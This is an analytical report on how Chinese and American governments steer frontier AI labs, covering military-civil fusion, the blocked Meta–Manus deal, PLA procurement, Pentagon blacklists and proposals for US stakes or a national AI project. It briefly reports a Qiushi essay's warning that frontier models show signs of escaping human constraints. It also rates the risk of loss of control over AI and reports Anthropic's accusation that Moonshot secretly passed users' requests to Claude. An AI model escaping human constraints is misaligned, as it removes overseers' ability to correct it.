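Chinese leaders have tried to connect the defence industry with the civilian economy since the late 1970s. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces the history. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods, partly to make them more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a pillar of his defence policy. Under Xi, the civilian economy is meant to help the People's Liberation Army (PLA) more than the reverse.

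The State Council, China's cabinet, applied military-civil fusion to AI in its 2017 AI development plan. The plan calls for regular contact between universities, companies and defence firms, shared research facilities, and the use of AI in command decisions, war simulation and military equipment. It sets national goals but doesn't give orders to any particular company. Officials have since made it easier for civilian firms to bid for defence work. They also offer subsidies and tax incentives to firms that adapt their products for the army, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

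Beijing has used the phrase "military-civil fusion" less often in public in recent years. McFaul and colleagues don't know why, but they think the goals are the same. The results are more modest than the goals. Procurement reform has had mixed success, and state-owned firms still face little competition for major weapons. Private suppliers have become more active, but CSET's researchers cannot tell whether the policy caused this. The subsidies suggest that fusion is incomplete, although American officials sometimes talk as if every Chinese company already served the army. A government that could order companies to work for the army would have less need to pay them to do it.

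### How officials can steer a private company

The Chinese Communist Party's constitution requires a party organisation in any workplace with three or more members, and company law obliges firms to accommodate it. In a state-owned firm, the party committee decides major questions. In a private firm, it has a weaker formal role, checking that the company follows the law and party policy and organising workers. Global Voices' *Alibaba sues Pentagon to denounce being classified as a Chinese military affiliate* (2026) reports that Alibaba's shopping site Taobao has more than 300 party branches, which offer 300,000 delivery workers training, cheap meals and accommodation. Such branches give the party no say over how Alibaba trains its Qwen models. A committee that included a lab's managers could matter much more, because the party would hear of decisions early, but outsiders rarely see how such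 committees work.

Officials can also use golden shares, small state stakes of often about 1% that carry special rights such as choosing a director or vetoing certain decisions. State-owned firms backed by a fund of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, hold such shares in some Alibaba subsidiaries, including the video service Youku. These subsidiaries are content platforms, so the shares affect what Alibaba shows its audience more directly than how it builds models.

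The Chinese state has bought a direct stake in DeepSeek, which took outside money for the first time in 2026, raising about $7.4 billion. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* reports that investors had to put their money into a partnership run by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, with no voting rights and a five-year ban on selling. Only the state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund could invest in DeepSeek directly, keep its votes and avoid the ban on selling. The internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, which The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) names among the biggest outside backers, got no vote. Liang put in about $3 billion himself and kept control, so the fund probably can't outvote him, though it can press him with questions that the other outside investors can't. A second round of nearly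 $16 billion followed in October, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions took part.

Beijing could use computing power to influence private labs more than it does now. The state owns many of China's AI supercomputers, but Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, trains on rented machines and prefers providers abroad. The American rule on remote use of advanced chips, in force since 19 November 2026, threatens that supply. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person who knows Moonshot's operations, who said that computing available in China could not replace what the company might lose, and that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more. Moonshot now plans to approach Chinese chipmakers,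 and DeepSeek's V4 already runs on Huawei chips. The American rule may well slow the Chinese labs, but it also pushes them towards suppliers that Beijing can control more easily.

Foreign critics cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017 more than any other Chinese statute. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Anyone who obstructs them can face up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is criminal. American officials often treat article 7 as proof that any Chinese company must spy on request. Chinese officials reply that article 8 protects lawful rights and interests, and that the law doesn't oblige anyone to break the laws of other countries.

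Nobody outside China has a good way to settle that argument, because the law also keeps the requests secret. A company that objected could complain about the agency to higher authorities. American intelligence agencies also compel technology companies to hand over data, but a company can contest the order in a special court, as Yahoo did unsuccessfully in 2008.

For AI, the intelligence law matters mainly when people use a model hosted by a Chinese lab. If a European engineer pastes a design into a chatbot that DeepSeek runs in China, an agency could ask DeepSeek for the conversation. DeepSeek would have no copy of it if her employer ran the published weights on its own server.

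Regulators check consumer products much more openly. From 2022 China required internet platforms to register their algorithms, and from 2023 it required generative AI services for the public to pass a security assessment and register before release. Loesel (2026) recounts in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* how regulators began to withhold approval until they were satisfied that a model was safe and conformed to "core socialist values", which turned registration into licensing. The 2023 rules do not cover research or services that the public in China cannot use. Officials therefore control what a chatbot tells Chinese users much more closely than what its developer builds in the laboratory.

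Chinese regulators don't always need a rule to change how private companies' software behaves. After delivery workers went on strike over the pressure that algorithms put on them, regulators summoned Taobao, Jingdong and Meituan and told them to adjust the algorithms, abolish penalties for late deliveries and introduce rest time. According to Global Voices, the authorities also arrested workers and cracked down on the strikes.

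### The forced return of Manus

Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company, came into conflict with the Chinese state. It makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. Its founders had moved the headquarters to Singapore, cut most of the staff in China and stopped serving Chinese customers. On 29 December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying the company, for about $2 billion according to press reports.

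On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to undo it. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) describes the announcement as a one-line statement. The NDRC acted under 2021 rules on the security review of foreign investment, which require a filing before a foreign buyer takes control of a Chinese business in fields such as key technologies. Material influence over the target's staff, finances or technology can count as control.

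The government did not explain why its rules covered a company in Singapore. Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, infers in *The Meta-Manus deal* that regulators disregarded the address because Manus's technology, engineers and data came from China. Zhou also thinks they objected to a possible transfer of algorithms without an export licence, to the loss of Chinese data, and to strengthening a leading American company. The last objection would best explain why officials intervened after the company had left China.

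Beijing could also restrict individuals' travel. It reportedly stopped two of Manus's co-founders from travelling abroad, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*. In 2025 the press also reported that DeepSeek had held some employees' passports and that officials had advised leading AI researchers not to visit the United States. A company can move its registration abroad in a few weeks, but most of its engineers still have Chinese passports and families in China.

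In August, Tencent and other original shareholders bought Manus back from Meta (Caixin, *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus*, 2026). The company resumed independent operations under its founders on 1 September, according to the state newspaper Global Times (*AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, 2026). In October it raised more than $500 million. Press reports had valued it at $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid, and its two co-founders had by then appeared at a product launch in Singapore. Manus is building teams to develop products for the Chinese market, which it had abandoned.

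Manus could not realistically refuse. The 2021 rules let officials order the sale of shares and the unwinding of a deal, and under China's foreign investment law a security review decision is final. The state used its power to stop a sale and, as far as anyone has reported, did not tell Manus what to build. Blocking a deal is much easier than directing research, because officials only need to know that the deal is happening, while directing research takes expertise and the researchers' cooperation. Manus's plan to make products for China could be a concession to Beijing, but the company also has commercial reasons to return to its home market after losing its American buyer.

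*The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, argued that the ban did not stop AI companies from going abroad. They can still sell abroad, but selling the whole company to an American buyer now looks close to impossible. *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Withers, reports that China's securities regulator is tightening control of the offshore structures that Chinese companies have used to list their shares.

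### What the army buys

The best public evidence on military work comes from the PLA's own contract notices. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices, published between January 2023 and December 2024, that announced the winners of AI-related contracts. They found the notices with keyword searches and a language model, and checked a sample by hand. The contracts covered goods such as language and vision models, drones, simulators and logistics systems. At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organisations, and the researchers looked closely at the 338 that won two or more. They classed a company as state-owned if it described itself that way, and called the other companies nontraditional vendors.

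| Type of supplier | Organisations with two or more contracts | Total published value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State-owned companies** | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| **Nontraditional vendors** | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| **Research institutions** | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but received only about a quarter of the money. Established suppliers still led, with the state electronics group CETC winning 90 contracts, compared with 20 for the most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital. Defence-linked universities were also among the top winners. Tsinghua, where Zhipu originated, won seven contracts.

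Two of the private suppliers are less independent than the word "private" suggests. iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and its new owners included iFlytek executives. Sichuan Tengden was founded in 2016 by a former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute and received large investments from two regional governments. It sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, one of the first known cases in which a company outside the state sector supplied the Chinese military with a complete weapons system. Tengden is the kind of supplier the architects of military-civil fusion hoped for, but it is a drone maker rather than an AI lab and was close to the defence industry from the start.

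The private suppliers that the study profiles sell drones, satellite-image software, speech tools and combat simulators. The frontier labs DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu aren't among them. Only five of the 331 organisations with identifiable headquarters are in Zhejiang, where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based. The published contracts of all 243 nontraditional vendors total about half the ceiling of the one agreement that the Pentagon gave Anthropic in July 2025. Judging by public contracts alone, the American military has had closer dealings with American frontier labs than the PLA has had with Chinese ones.

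Public contracts are a limited guide, however. The data exclude classified purchases, which are probably the most sensitive ones, and more than a quarter of the notices give no value. A 2021 CSET study judged the PLA's spending on AI to be roughly equal to the American military's, so the $535.5 million in the published notices is probably well short of the total. The data also stop in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese labs famous, so they don't cover any later rush by army units to adopt those labs' models.

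A procurement notice names the contractor, not the model inside the product. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' weights, so an army supplier can build on them without asking. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence services. The official cited more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in procurement records and said the company had provided services to PLA research institutes. The mentions prove little about DeepSeek's own conduct, since anyone can download its model. The services would prove much more, but the official did not publish evidence of them.

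*China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examined thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from the same two years. It found that the PLA was seeking AI in every domain, including tools to support commanders' decisions and software to merge data from many sensors. Many of the requests set short deadlines, which suits products built on an existing open model.

Anthropic found a more direct link by accident. In a September 2026 report, it accused Moonshot of secretly passing users' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. One Kimi user had uploaded Chinese surveillance data and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. The data included video from hundreds of cameras, some of them outside PLA facilities, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. If Anthropic is right, somebody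 with access to sensitive state data was using a private lab's ordinary product, and the lab sent the data to an American company. This suggests that security bodies use Kimi but don't supervise Moonshot very closely.

### American blacklists and the companies' denials

The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, saying the company's research helped to modernise China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The Pentagon keeps a separate list, under Section 1260H, of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. It may not contract with these companies and, from 2027, may not buy their products through third parties. The Pentagon added Alibaba to this list on 8 June 2026, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting*. It also added the search company Baidu and the carmaker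 BYD that month.

Alibaba sued. A spokesperson denied that it was a military company or "part of any military-civil fusion strategy", in Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026). The Pentagon defended the listing with public records, mostly news reports, which Global Voices summarises:

- Alibaba had a joint venture with Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, that supplies precise positioning from China's Beidou satellites. Alibaba gave up its 50% share in 2018, but its executives allegedly still control a large stake.
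- It builds data centres with the state-owned operator China Mobile.
- Its representatives sit on an AI standards committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also oversees much of the defence industry.
- It develops censorship software and sells it to other companies.

The Norinco venture is the only item in the Pentagon's evidence with a clear military connection, and it is old. Technology companies sit on standards committees in most countries, and Alibaba argues that American firms in China obey the same censorship laws. Selling censorship tools goes further than obeying the law, but it isn't military work. The evidence shows a company whose plans fit the government's, as one would expect of any large company in an economy where the state owns the telephone networks and power stations.

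Listing has affected lobbying as well as contracts. A new law barred the Pentagon from dealing with any company whose lobbyists also worked for a listed firm, and Washington lobbyists dropped Alibaba. On 26 October a federal judge in San Jose ordered the government not to enforce the ban against companies that share lobbyists with Alibaba. According to Fakti's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026), the judge thought Alibaba was likely to win its First Amendment claim because it had lost chances to put its case to Congress and officials. Alibaba is still on the list while the court examines the Pentagon's evidence.

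Four weeks later the Commerce Department put Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, on the Entity List. Apex had business with Megaspeed, a cloud company under investigation for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. Alibaba called the listing erroneous and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*.

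Moonshot also faces an accusation from Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, who said in July that it had distilled Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Moonshot has attributed Kimi K3's performance to its own design changes. China's commerce ministry has denied that accusations of industrial-scale distillation have any factual or legal basis, and has threatened countermeasures. Copying Anthropic's model would be a commercial offence, but it wouldn't show that Moonshot works for the army.

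### Whether American practice is becoming Chinese

| Dimension | China's leading labs | America's leading labs |
|---|---|---|
| **Ownership** | Founders and private investors, with some state funds and, in some subsidiaries, golden shares | Founders, private investors and public shareholders |
| **Funding** | Mostly private, with a larger state share | Almost entirely private |
| **Direction** | Labs choose their research; officials can summon companies and veto deals | Labs choose their research; officials press them through contracts and threats |
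| **Access** | Registration before release to the Chinese public | Unpublished review of the leading closed models; one shutdown by export order |
| **Information** | A legal duty to help intelligence agencies, in secret | Court-supervised orders for data, and voluntary briefings on models and discoveries |

Loesel argued in May 2026 that the United States is copying China. He expects American reviews to become a licensing requirement, as China's registration scheme did, because a government that can block a lab's revenue can demand concessions. The Commerce Department's actions the next month supported his argument. It lifted its order against Anthropic after the company made promises about future models. The United States can also block foreign purchases on security grounds. Zhou compares China's review with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States because both have wide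 discretion and look past the formal structure of a deal.

China's rules are clearer than America's in one respect. Chinese labs can read their registration requirements, though terms such as "core socialist values" may be vague, whereas the White House hasn't published its review framework. Beijing also plans to put more of its system into law. On 3 November 2026 the NDRC promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. The same month an essay from the party journal Qiushi warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. According to China's account of the meeting between Xi and President Trump in Shenzhen, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved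 in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America did not find this in any written statement from the talks.

A Chinese AI law could make models safer while also giving the Communist Party more control over the labs. The phrase "human control" doesn't specify which humans are in control, and the officials who would enforce such a law already decide which chatbots the public may use.

Chinese and American officials apply pressure in similar ways, but companies can do much more to resist it in the United States. American courts have ruled both for and against the government in Anthropic's cases, and Alibaba, a Chinese company on a Pentagon blacklist, won an injunction against the department. No court reviewed China's order against Manus. Elections and political opposition can also change American policy, while Chinese labs must depend on the Communist Party to reverse its own decisions.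 Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules for large models within hours of taking office, Republicans and Democrats have demanded that Commerce explain its export order, and a later president could drop the reviews.

China and the United States differ most in how they treat open refusal. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, publicly criticised China's banking system as outdated. On 3 November the $37 billion share sale of Ant, Alibaba's finance affiliate, was suspended, and Ma soon vanished from public view. Alibaba later paid a $2.75 billion antitrust fine for forcing merchants to choose between platforms. Regulators elsewhere also fine dominant platforms, and Ant's lending did raise real concerns, but other founders almost certainly noticed the timing. Amodei refused the Pentagon just as publicly, and Anthropic sued the government and still sold its shares to the public nine months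 later.

Few American organisations have used their freedom to refuse the government. Anthropic's main competitors accepted the Pentagon's terms, and universities cut foreign ties when officials asked. If labs decided that refusing was too damaging, American officials would get much of the obedience that Chinese officials get, even though the labs could still go to court.

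## Public ownership and a national AI project

American officials have mostly tried to steer labs that private investors own. Some politicians, researchers and executives want the government to go further and become an owner of or partner in frontier AI, or build it itself. Their plans range from giving the public a few per cent of OpenAI to moving the country's best AI researchers into a secret facility. Most of the plans would leave the labs in private hands, though people often call them all nationalisation.

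### Five kinds of public control

Nationalisation means the state takes ownership of an existing company, whether or not the shareholders want to sell. With a government shareholding, the state owns part of a company and has whatever votes come with its shares. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president order a company to fill government contracts before its other work, without changing who owns it. In a public-private partnership, the government and companies share costs and decisions under a contract. The government sets up and pays for a state-run project from the start, as it did with the Manhattan Project, even if contractors do much of the work.

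| | Ownership | Funding | Direction | Access | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nationalisation** | State takes over an existing company | State, plus any customers who stay | State | State | State |
| **Government shareholding** | State owns part; the company keeps the weights | Investors, including the state | Whoever has the votes | Company | Company, with limited duties to shareholders |
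| **Defense Production Act order** | Company | Government pays for what it orders | Government for that order, company for the rest | Government goes to the front of the queue | Company, though officials can demand data |
| **Public-private partnership** | As the contract provides | Both | Both | Partners first | Shared between the partners |
| **State-run project** | State | State | State, with contractors | State | State |

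Ownership of a company and control over its work are often separate. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can decide what a company's staff work on next week without taking ownership of anything, whereas a shareholder with a tenth of the votes may be unable to decide anything.

Some governments own or are buying stakes in AI companies. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund holds 51% of HUMAIN, which builds data centres and an Arabic language model, and the state-controlled oil company Aramco has bought the other 49%, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *PIF and Aramco Complete HUMAIN Deal to Expand Saudi Arabia’s AI Capabilities*. Canada is putting up to C$1.6 billion into Cohere, a Toronto AI developer. BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake* reports that the money will arrive in stages and that Cohere will report regularly on the jobs and investment it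 brings to Canada. Neither company's models rival the best American ones, so these governments are buying domestic suppliers rather than control of the most advanced AI.

### Plans for a government project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some kind of project to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028. He reasoned that officials would recognize the technology's military importance as it improved, and that no start-up could protect it from Chinese spies. He expected the arrangement to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin rather than a military takeover of the labs. Labs, cloud companies and the government would form something like a joint venture, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. By 2026 officials were treating frontier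 models as security assets, as he had predicted, but they had chosen to control releases and had not started a project to build the models themselves.

That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission took up the idea. Its first recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it described as AI at least as good as people at every mental task. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they need. This would have been a public-private partnership backed by the Defense Production Act, and the companies would have kept ownership of their models. Critics pointed out that the commission offered little evidence that China had a comparable project.

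*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) argued that a Manhattan Project for AI would invite attack. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They thought supporters of such a project wrongly assumed that China would wait quietly while the United States acquired the means to dominate it. They expected China to steal from the project, then corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. America could do the same to a Chinese project. They called this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

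A Chinese general who fears what a model can do has much the same reason to sabotage it whether it belongs to OpenAI or the US government. A national project would probably still be more provocative, because a government that announces a race to dominance declares its intentions in a way that a company selling subscriptions does not. Barnett and Scher (2025) explain in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that deterrence by sabotage also requires an unusual level of security at each project, good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough for rival states to watch the work and interfere. A project that reached RAND's highest security level would remove the visibility that this deterrence relies on.

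The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a national AI project that Washington has launched. President Trump created it in November 2025 through an executive order that compares its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The mission connects the supercomputers and scientific data of the department's national laboratories into one platform, where researchers can train scientific models and use AI agents to test hypotheses in fields including fusion, critical materials and biotechnology. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. The government supplies the laboratories and data, and the companies supply chips and models that they continue to own. Genesis is therefore a partnership for using frontier AI in science. It doesn't compete with private labs, and the order provided no new money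 for it to do so.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a more ambitious partnership between the United States, which would lead it, and its allies. The partnership would start with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining frontier efforts and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Members would carry out the largest training runs together at heavily guarded sites, and access to advanced chips would be the incentive to join. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, expects this to look more legitimate and less hostile than a project belonging to one state or a few technology companies. The plan assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger amounts of computing, and he accepts that training methods that need less computing would weaken the case for it. It also assumes that allies would trust Washington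 to share, which was easier to assume before the Fable order of June 2026.

### Whether one project would be safer

Security is the strongest of the four arguments that advocates make for a single project. Guarding one site is easier than guarding several companies with data centres around the world. The leading labs could not yet stop a determined foreign intelligence service, and a government project could begin with isolated networks and vetted staff. But governments lose secrets too. Soviet spies at Los Alamos, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on details of the first plutonium bomb. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the National Security Agency, and other hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. A single national project would also carry the risk that one break-in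 could take everything the country had.

Vetting would also shut out many foreign researchers, and others would not want to give up publishing, company shares or the right to change employers. A government could offer high salaries, but would find it harder to offer these. The state can also help guard the labs without owning them, so this premise supports protection more than ownership.

The second claim is that a project without domestic competitors could use its lead for safety, testing a dangerous model for months without being overtaken. This would work only if the lead survived the merger. The American lead is about half a year, and vetting Anthropic alone took the Pentagon 18 months. Officials could move faster, but bringing several rival research teams into one secure organisation would still use up some of the lead. China would presumably speed up as well once it saw the project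 form. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to frontier AI, rated both a national project and today's lightly regulated private race on four dangers.

| Danger | National project | Lightly regulated private labs |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss of control over AI** | High | High |
| **Misuse by criminals or terrorists** | Low | High |
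| **War between great powers** | High | Mid |
| **Lasting bad government, such as a stable dictatorship** | High | Mid |

These are judgments, not measurements, and the two researchers favour neither scenario. Still, the pattern is plausible. Centralising the work keeps dangerous models away from criminals but does little to make a model controllable, because a government racing another also has reasons to skip tests. The researchers also ask how such a project would recognise that its own strategy had become too dangerous, and it is difficult to see who inside it would have an interest in raising the question.

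The third claim is that if AI is going to decide the balance of power, elected officials should direct it, not company founders. This is a strong argument because voters can't remove founders. At Anthropic, seven founders control most shareholder votes, and any four of them can decide how to cast the controlling share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

Democratic control of a secret national project may amount to control by the president and a few officials. Legislators would see only what the executive showed them, as they did during the Manhattan Project, and most could not discuss it with their constituents. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church found that American intelligence agencies had spied on citizens illegally for decades while Congress did little to supervise them. A national project could have an inspector general, a cleared committee of both parties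 and outside evaluators, and would be much less dangerous if Congress wrote these into law before the work began. It would still remove one check that the private system has. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and take the argument to court, while government employees and contractors inside a national project could only resign.

The remaining argument for a national project is that it would end the race between American companies. The race is real. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic's filing for its share sale presents self-improving AI as the core of its plan and warns that the company will lose to rivals if it fails to achieve it. Anthropic also won't slow down alone, since it wants any measures to pace development to bind the whole industry. A single national project would solve that problem by removing domestic competition.

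Merging the labs into a national project would also leave the government with one source of advice about what its models can do, and nothing to compare it with. Competition has given officials a choice of suppliers and users a choice of products. The Defense Production Act offers a narrower remedy. It lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust suits over those agreements. Officials used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. An agreement among the labs on, for example, minimum testing times would address the same problem without merging them, although it could not bind Chinese labs any more than a national project could.

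### What the law allows

The Defense Production Act gives the president less power over a lab than people often assume, because it is much better suited to getting more of an existing product than to getting one the company declines to make. Officials can require a company to accept a government order and deliver it ahead of other customers' orders if national defence needs it. They can also demand information, and that power was the legal basis for President Biden's 2023 reporting rule for large models. But when Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the act in February 2026, he wanted a product without Anthropic's two bans. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may normally reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued both points, but the regulations also let Commerce direct otherwise.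 No court has decided whether the act can force a company to retrain a model.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills without authorization from Congress. The companies' presidents were to keep running the mills for the government. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black held that seizing private property to keep production going was lawmaking, a power the Constitution gives to Congress.

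Courts now rely most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. In 1947 Congress had considered a seizure power for labour disputes and left it out of the law, so Truman's power was at its weakest.

A president who seized a frontier lab would probably have weak legal authority to do so. The original Defense Production Act let the government requisition supplies and equipment, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A provision of the Selective Service Act, the law on military conscription, still lets the president take over a plant that refuses to give priority to certain orders for the armed forces. The provision covers "articles or materials", and a lab's lawyers would first dispute whether a hosted model is either.

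Congress could authorise a seizure, but the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Courts usually measure this by what a willing buyer would pay. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property for this purpose, so the government would still owe compensation if it took only a lab's weights and methods. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion when the company filed to sell shares. That is nearly eight times what all federal agencies committed to research and development in 2024.

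The compensation rule makes it expensive for the government to take ownership of the labs, but officials can pressure them without paying. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took Fable off the market without acquiring any property or paying Anthropic. As long as officials can get commitments from the labs this way, they have little reason to ask Congress for a trillion dollars.

### From Intel to OpenAI's offer

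The US government's recent purchases of company shares began with hardware. In August 2025 it acquired nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly using grants that Congress had already promised the company, and became its largest shareholder. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) gives a total of $11.1 billion, which includes earlier grants. The stake came with no board seats, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. According to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*, the government may buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories. This option affects Intel's decisions more than the government's votes do, because it makes such a sale more costly for the other shareholders and so pushes Intel to keep control, as officials want.

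Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that OpenAI pitched in 2025 the idea of the government taking stakes in AI labs. In April 2026 the company proposed a public wealth fund that would share the returns from AI with every citizen. In the first week of June, Senator Bernie Sanders called for the government to take half of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Days later, Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that his economics and Sanders's were not that far apart (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*).

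Trump's advisers disagreed about how to use the shares. Semafor reports that Bessent would have used them to seed Trump Accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Microsoft and Meta showed little enthusiasm for the share proposal. On 12 June, Lutnick issued the export order against Anthropic, which made it harder to arrange a friendly meeting about donating shares.

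In July the press reported a more definite offer. Altman proposed that every leading American AI developer put 5% of its shares into a public fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money. SAN values OpenAI's 5% at nearly $43 billion, based on a company valuation of $852 billion, and notes that the fund would probably need an act of Congress. The plan would cost OpenAI's owners less than it seems to, since their rivals would give up the same share, and a government that shared in the labs' profits might regulate them more gently. Altman may also sincerely want the public to benefit.

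Whether a lab's gift of a stake to the government is voluntary depends on what the lab expects in return. In disputes over building permits, the Supreme Court has held that officials may not demand property as a condition of a permit unless the demand is related to the harm the project would cause. A lab that gave up a 5% stake while waiting for officials to clear its next model might have a similar complaint, though few labs would make it.

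By early December the government still held no shares in a frontier lab. In an interview published on 1 October, Trump said he would not nationalise the labs, but when asked about taking shares in them he replied, "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration have both denied discussing a stake in that company. In late November Trump turned to the idea of a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia. Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) relays reports that senior officials consider him serious, though he had not raised it with the company, and that Bessent objects because Nvidia doesn't need the help.

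### What a tenth of Anthropic would control

Anthropic's October 2026 filing makes it possible to work out what a stake like the one in Intel would be worth in votes. The company has five classes of share, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes:

- **Class A** is the ordinary share that the public can buy. All Class A shares together can never have more than 49.9% of the vote.
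- **Class F** is a single share with 50.1% of the vote and no claim on profits. It belongs to a company that the seven founders own.
- **Class T** is a single share that lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five independent trustees, elect most of the board.
- **Class N** has a claim on profits but almost no votes. Amazon and Google hold shares of this kind.
- **Class E** gives employees votes on a few special matters.

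If the government bought 10% of the Class A shares, which carry 49.9% of the votes, it would hold 4.99% of the total vote. The same calculation applies to the founders. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives each founder about 3.2% of Class A after the offering, and 1.6% of the total vote.

Ten per cent of the whole company would be a bigger holding than ten per cent of its Class A shares, because Class N shares count towards Anthropic's value but not its votes. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies about 17 billion shares in total. The founders' percentages imply around 7.5 billion Class A shares. A tenth of the company, if held entirely as Class A, would be about 1.7 billion shares, or a little over a fifth of that class.

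| The government's holding | Share of ordinary votes | Directors it could elect alone |
|---|---|---|
| **10% of Class A** | 4.99% | None |
| **10% of the company, all in Class A** | About 11% | None |
| **10% of the company, all in Class N** | Almost none | None |
| **Every Class A share** | 49.9% | None |
| **10% of Class A after the founders' share lapses** | 10% | None |

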